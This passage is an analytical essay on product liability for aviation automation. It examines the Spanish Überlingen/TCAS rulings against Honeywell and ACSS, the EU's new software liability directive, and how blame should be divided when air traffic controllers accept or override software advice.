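The defendants were Honeywell, based in New Jersey, and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), based in Arizona. The families first sued in the United States, but in 2005 a federal court in New Jersey declined to hear the case, at the companies' request, because it thought Spain was a better place to hear it (Hernández Rodríguez, 2012, *Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens*). Spain's main connection with the accident was that the Tupolev had been flying to Barcelona. American companies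 often benefit when such cases move abroad because the foreign court may apply a law that suits them better. But the Spanish courts applied New Jersey law to Honeywell and Arizona law to ACSS, under a 1973 Hague convention on product liability.

The families alleged three defects:

- The units did not reverse their commands when their own specification required it (a manufacturing defect).
- The specification was itself flawed, and better software existed (a design defect).
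- The pilot manual did not make clear that TCAS took priority over the controller (an information defect).

Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, ended the case with *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), which also sets out the two earlier rulings. The total for the first judgment comes from *The Überlingen Case* (2012), a presentation by Starrantino and Finocchiaro, both EUROCONTROL staff.

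| | First judgment, 2010 | Appeal, 2012 | Supreme court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | Manual | Manual, manufacturing and design | Manual and manufacturing |
| Who was responsible | Air traffic control 60%, crew 20%, manufacturers 20% | The manufacturers alone | Air traffic control and the manufacturers |
| Total awards | About $10.5 million | $66 million | About $42 million |

The last two totals leave out what Honeywell paid to the many families who settled with it during the appeal. None of the courts awarded punitive damages, because they did not think the companies had meant to cause harm (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015, *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*).

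### Why TCAS never reversed its commands

Version 7.0 of the TCAS software was supposed to reverse its commands if one crew disobeyed and both aircraft kept moving in the same vertical direction. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew disobeyed, but TCAS never told the Boeing to climb.

TCAS Version 7.0 could reverse a command only if the two aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in altitude. Its reversal logic was meant to prevent repeated reversals during an encounter. But two aircraft that descend together may stay within 100 feet of each other in altitude until they collide, in which case TCAS would never issue the reversal they need.

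The manufacturing claim therefore depended on how far apart the aircraft had been. If they had stayed within 100 feet of each other, the units had worked as specified and the fault lay in the specification. If they had been farther apart for long enough, the units had failed.

The appeal court concluded that the TCAS units had failed. They were supposed to update altitudes every second, but their recordings repeatedly showed the same altitude for four seconds. The court inferred that the units had processed altitudes too slowly and so missed the chance to reverse, which existed only in the last 23 seconds.

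The companies replied that the units recorded altitude less often than they processed it, and only in steps of 128 feet. An aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute takes about six seconds to lose 128 feet, so the recorded altitude could easily stay the same for four. This explanation works only up to a certain rate of descent:

128 feet ÷ 4 seconds = 32 feet per second = 1,920 feet per minute

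The Tribunal Supremo noted that the descent had been much faster than 1,200 feet per minute at some of these moments, but did not say whether the rate had exceeded 1,920.

The finding is open to doubt. The first judge had thought it possible or even probable that the gap exceeded 100 feet, but wanted more certainty. Under the American law that applied, the families only had to show that this was more likely than not. The Tribunal Supremo could correct only obvious errors of fact, so it left the appeal court's finding in place without reweighing the expert evidence. Honeywell pointed to the German investigators' conclusion that the conditions for a reversal were never met.

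### The manual and the crew

All three courts found the manual defective because it did not state firmly enough that pilots must follow TCAS when a controller tells them to do something else. The airline had based its own manual and training on the defective one. The Tribunal Supremo thought the manual needed to be particularly clear because Europe had only recently made TCAS compulsory and Russia did not require it.

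The companies argued that nobody had shown how better wording would have prevented the collision. The court answered that, in common experience, adequate warnings prevent the harm they warn about, and that otherwise the law would have no reason to require them. The court was relying on a general presumption. Training based on a clear rule might well have made the Tupolev's instructor listen to the copilot who pointed out the command to climb, but the court had no direct evidence that it would have.

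The German investigators had listed the crew's continued descent as an immediate cause of the accident, but the Tribunal Supremo accepted the appeal court's view that the crew were not legally to blame. The controller had sounded certain and seemed to have an overview of the traffic. The controller had also given the wrong position for the other aircraft, so the crew could have believed there was a third aircraft that TCAS did not show. The two findings are compatible because people can cause an accident without being at fault.

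The crew's disobedience did not excuse the manufacturers either. The designers had included reversals because experience showed that some pilots do not follow TCAS commands, so the manufacturers could hardly argue that disobedience was unforeseeable. A crew that followed the controller instead of TCAS today would have a weaker excuse, since international rules have clearly stated since 2003 that TCAS takes priority.

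### Why certification was only a partial defence

The Tribunal Supremo struck out the design defect because the companies had not been free to change the design. The FAA had fixed the requirements for version 7.0 in 1998, and manufacturers needed its authorisation to make and sell the units. Work on a better reversal logic began in 2000, but the FAA approved the final version only in April 2009, almost seven years after the collision. A manufacturer that changed the design alone might also have disrupted the coordination between its units and those of its competitors.

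This defence covers only what the authority prescribed. Approval of a design does not prove that the units match it, and the approval did not excuse an unclear manual. The court also did not accept that a better design had been technically impossible, since the appeal court had found that one existed in 2000.

The companies also argued that TCAS had not created any danger, only failed to remove one. The court rejected this argument, comparing TCAS to airbags, seat belts and fire protection systems, which are defective if a fault stops them from preventing the harm they are meant to prevent. The same reasoning could apply to the maker of a ground conflict alert that failed to sound because of a fault.

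*Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation* points out that victims cannot hold standard-setters and certifiers liable for their design choices, while the manufacturer avoids liability because it had to comply with those choices. No court examined whether nine years was a reasonable time to fix a fault that had contributed to a disaster, though regulators may have good reasons to be slow, since a hasty change to TCAS could cause other collisions.

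### Paying for Zurich's share

The appeal court had excused the Zurich control centre because TCAS was the last barrier and should have prevented the collision whatever went wrong earlier. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed, listing the faulty communications, the lack of staff and the controller's failure to check whether the instruction had solved the conflict. It assigned half the responsibility to the centre because the centre and TCAS had both failed and either could have prevented the accident. By that reasoning, responsibility would be split equally between any two failed safeguards, however badly each had failed.

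The appeal court had ordered each company to pay $1.5 million for a typical death. The Tribunal Supremo cut ACSS's payment to $750,000 but left Honeywell's unchanged, solely because different state laws applied to them. Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, lets a court assign fault to somebody who is not a defendant, while New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, divides fault only among the parties to the case.

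### The EU's new rules on software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so the change will reach control rooms gradually. Under both directives, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new one makes several changes that matter for air traffic control software:

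- Software is explicitly a product, including AI software and software that a customer uses over a network. Under the 1985 directive, lawyers disagreed about software sold without a physical object.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if it comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
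- When a product exists to prevent damage, courts must consider its failure to do so in deciding whether it is defective.

The presumption may help victims more than disclosure does. In the Barcelona case, ACSS produced the TCAS source code, which filled several volumes, and the Tribunal Supremo remarked that a court plainly could not find an error by reading it.

An air traffic control company that develops a tool for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so it cannot avoid liability by building software in-house. Another person's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The 1985 directive already contained this rule, which would have denied ACSS its 50% reduction.

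The directive keeps the defence that a defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, so the liability gap between manufacturers and certifiers remains. It also compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some losses of property and data. An airline cannot use it to claim for a damaged aircraft, and there is no claim for a loss of separation that harms nobody.

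The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over negligence involving AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the negligence had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The withdrawal has a limited effect on controllers. According to its recitals, the proposal did not need to cover cases where AI only gave advice and a person then assessed the situation and acted, because the Commission thought such damage was easy enough to trace to the person. It therefore treated the controller's approval as clearly breaking the causal link between the software and the harm, although a controller who approves in a few seconds may have assessed very little.

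### Blame, control and responsibility

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish criticizes the tendency to blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

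Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot provide the oversight that most of them require. In Green's view, the policies do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

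The controllers' federation IFATCA argues in *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) that every failure is a human failure, because people build technology as well as use it. It therefore rejects the choice between blaming people and blaming machines. In its view, the question is how to divide responsibility among the people involved, including the operator, the supervisor, the designer, the decision maker and the politician. The federation considers it senseless to treat one of them as mainly responsible.

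IFATCA combines the idea of "joint" responsibility with a demand that the human operator always stay in control. This is awkward for its members, because if the controller is in control, a court has a good reason to look to the controller first, and the word "joint" doesn't specify how much responsibility to assign to anyone else. The federation could answer that designers and managers provide that control by giving controllers enough time and information to use it.

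Starrantino and Finocchiaro offer a more definite test. They compare the Swiss criminal judgment, which blamed Skyguide's managers, with the Barcelona appeal judgment, which blamed the manufacturers. In both, they see people who knew of a failing and had a duty to fix it but did not. Their test would focus on whoever could have fixed the problem before the shift began. But such a duty is fair only to those with the power to act. The Tribunal Supremo later removed the statement that the companies had not done what was necessary, because they had no permission to install the improvement.

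Defenders of the responsible controller make three main arguments:

- Somebody has to be able to explain a decision that endangered people, and software cannot be called to account.
- Designers cannot foresee every situation, so somebody has to be free to depart from the software's advice. IFATCA quotes the psychologist Paul Fitts, who already listed flexibility as an advantage of including people in air traffic control in 1951.
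- People often rescue situations that would otherwise end badly, and accident records contain few of these successes.

The last two are good reasons to give controllers authority, but they do not show that a controller should be blamed when the rescue fails. The first is a reason to require an explanation, which is different from punishment.

### A controller accepts bad advice

Suppose software recommends that an airliner descend from 36,000 to 34,000 feet to avoid crossing traffic. The software has missed an instruction that lets another aircraft climb to 35,000 feet. The controller accepts the recommendation after four seconds, and the two aircraft lose separation. TCAS steers them apart, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injures a passenger.

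A negligence claim would depend largely on what the controller could have noticed. If the screen showed the other aircraft climbing to 35,000 feet, a careful controller would have checked it before approving a descent through that level. If the screen showed the same outdated altitude that the software used, there was little to notice. The control company would normally be liable for its employee's carelessness. It could also be negligent itself, for example if it knew that the tool missed late instructions, or if it allowed so much traffic that controllers could only approve what they were shown. In the United States, the passenger would have to sue the federal government instead of the controller, and the government might claim immunity for installing the tool if that was a policy decision.

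In a product liability claim, the manufacturer would say that its software only gave advice. The Barcelona reasoning is a strong reply, because the Tribunal Supremo held that warnings must allow for foreseeable mistakes by users, and quickly approving advice that is usually reliable is a very foreseeable mistake. A certificate would protect the manufacturer only if the rules had prescribed the faulty part of the design. That is less likely for a recommendation tool than for TCAS, whose algorithms must match across manufacturers.

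A manufacturer's share of responsibility for an accident does not always determine how much it owes the victim. Suppose a passenger's loss is €1 million, and a court finds the manufacturer 60% responsible and the air traffic control company 40%. Under a rule like Arizona's, the manufacturer pays €600,000 and the passenger has to recover the rest from the control company. Under the new EU directive, the manufacturer owes the passenger the full €1 million and may then try to recover €400,000 from the control company under national law. The passenger could also claim from the airline, which owes compensation up to a limit without proof of fault.

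A state could be liable if it had handed over control of its airspace without a valid transfer, as Germany had in the Constance case, even without any finding about the controller or the software.

None of these routes necessarily makes the controller pay, so Elish's argument fits civil compensation poorly. It fits much better when nobody is injured. The passengers then have no product liability claim, and the manufacturer may never have to explain the error in court. But the controller could still be prosecuted in a country like Switzerland, which has convicted a controller after a loss of separation that injured nobody.

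Green's argument is most useful against the control company. If the company told its regulator that controllers would catch bad recommendations, a court could ask what evidence it had that they can do so in four seconds. Without such evidence, the approval step is a weak basis for clearing the company or blaming the controller. But Green studied government algorithms in general, and controllers often have independent information about the aircraft, so the company might be able to produce that evidence.

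Those who defend holding controllers responsible still have a point if the climbing aircraft was plainly visible, because a controller who never had to answer for an approval would have less reason to look. But punishing controllers for errors they could not have noticed would not make anyone's checks more effective.

### A controller rejects good advice

In another hypothetical case, the recommended descent is safe, but the controller rejects it and turns the airliner instead, and the turn causes the loss of separation and the injury.

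The manufacturer is in a much better position because its advice was correct, but it could still be liable. At Überlingen the crew also rejected correct advice, and the manufacturers had to pay anyway, partly because of the manual. The maker of a recommendation tool cannot sensibly tell controllers always to obey it, so the instructions would have to explain when the tool is reliable. If they did not, or if the tool had produced so many bad recommendations that a reasonable controller would distrust this one, the passenger might have a claim.

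A controller who sometimes overrides the software wrongly may still reduce errors overall, so a log showing that the controller refused a safe solution can make a negligence claim look stronger than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 judgements, the tool made 10 errors. A controller who overrode it on a good but imperfect warning sign corrected eight of them and introduced four new ones, leaving six.

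| What the controller does | Errors after following the tool | Errors after overriding it | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides on a good warning sign | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If courts and employers blame controllers mainly for failed overrides, a controller who corrects eight of the automation's errors but makes four failed overrides would be blamed four times, while a less safe controller who never overrides it would not be blamed at all. Controllers would soon learn to accept everything the automation proposes. The eight corrections would be no defence, because nobody would have been hurt and the errors might not have been recorded.

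The control company would normally pay in this case too, and a state liable in the first case would be liable here for the same reason. The company might share the fault if its training had encouraged controllers to distrust the tool or had never told them which warning signs were reliable.

Elish's argument protects this controller less, because the controller had real control and used it to choose the turn. Green's argument is stronger here, since people who override good advice can make a system perform worse than the software would alone. This case is also harder than the first for defenders of human judgement. If they want controllers to be free to override software in situations nobody foresaw, they have to accept that some reasonable overrides will go wrong and that controllers should not be punished for them.

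A court could test whether an override was reasonable by replaying the traffic to other controllers up to the moment of the decision, without telling them the outcome. If most of them also rejected the advice, it would be hard to call the decision negligent. The same test would work for a controller who accepted bad advice, as long as the others also had only four seconds to decide and saw the bad recommendation among many good ones.
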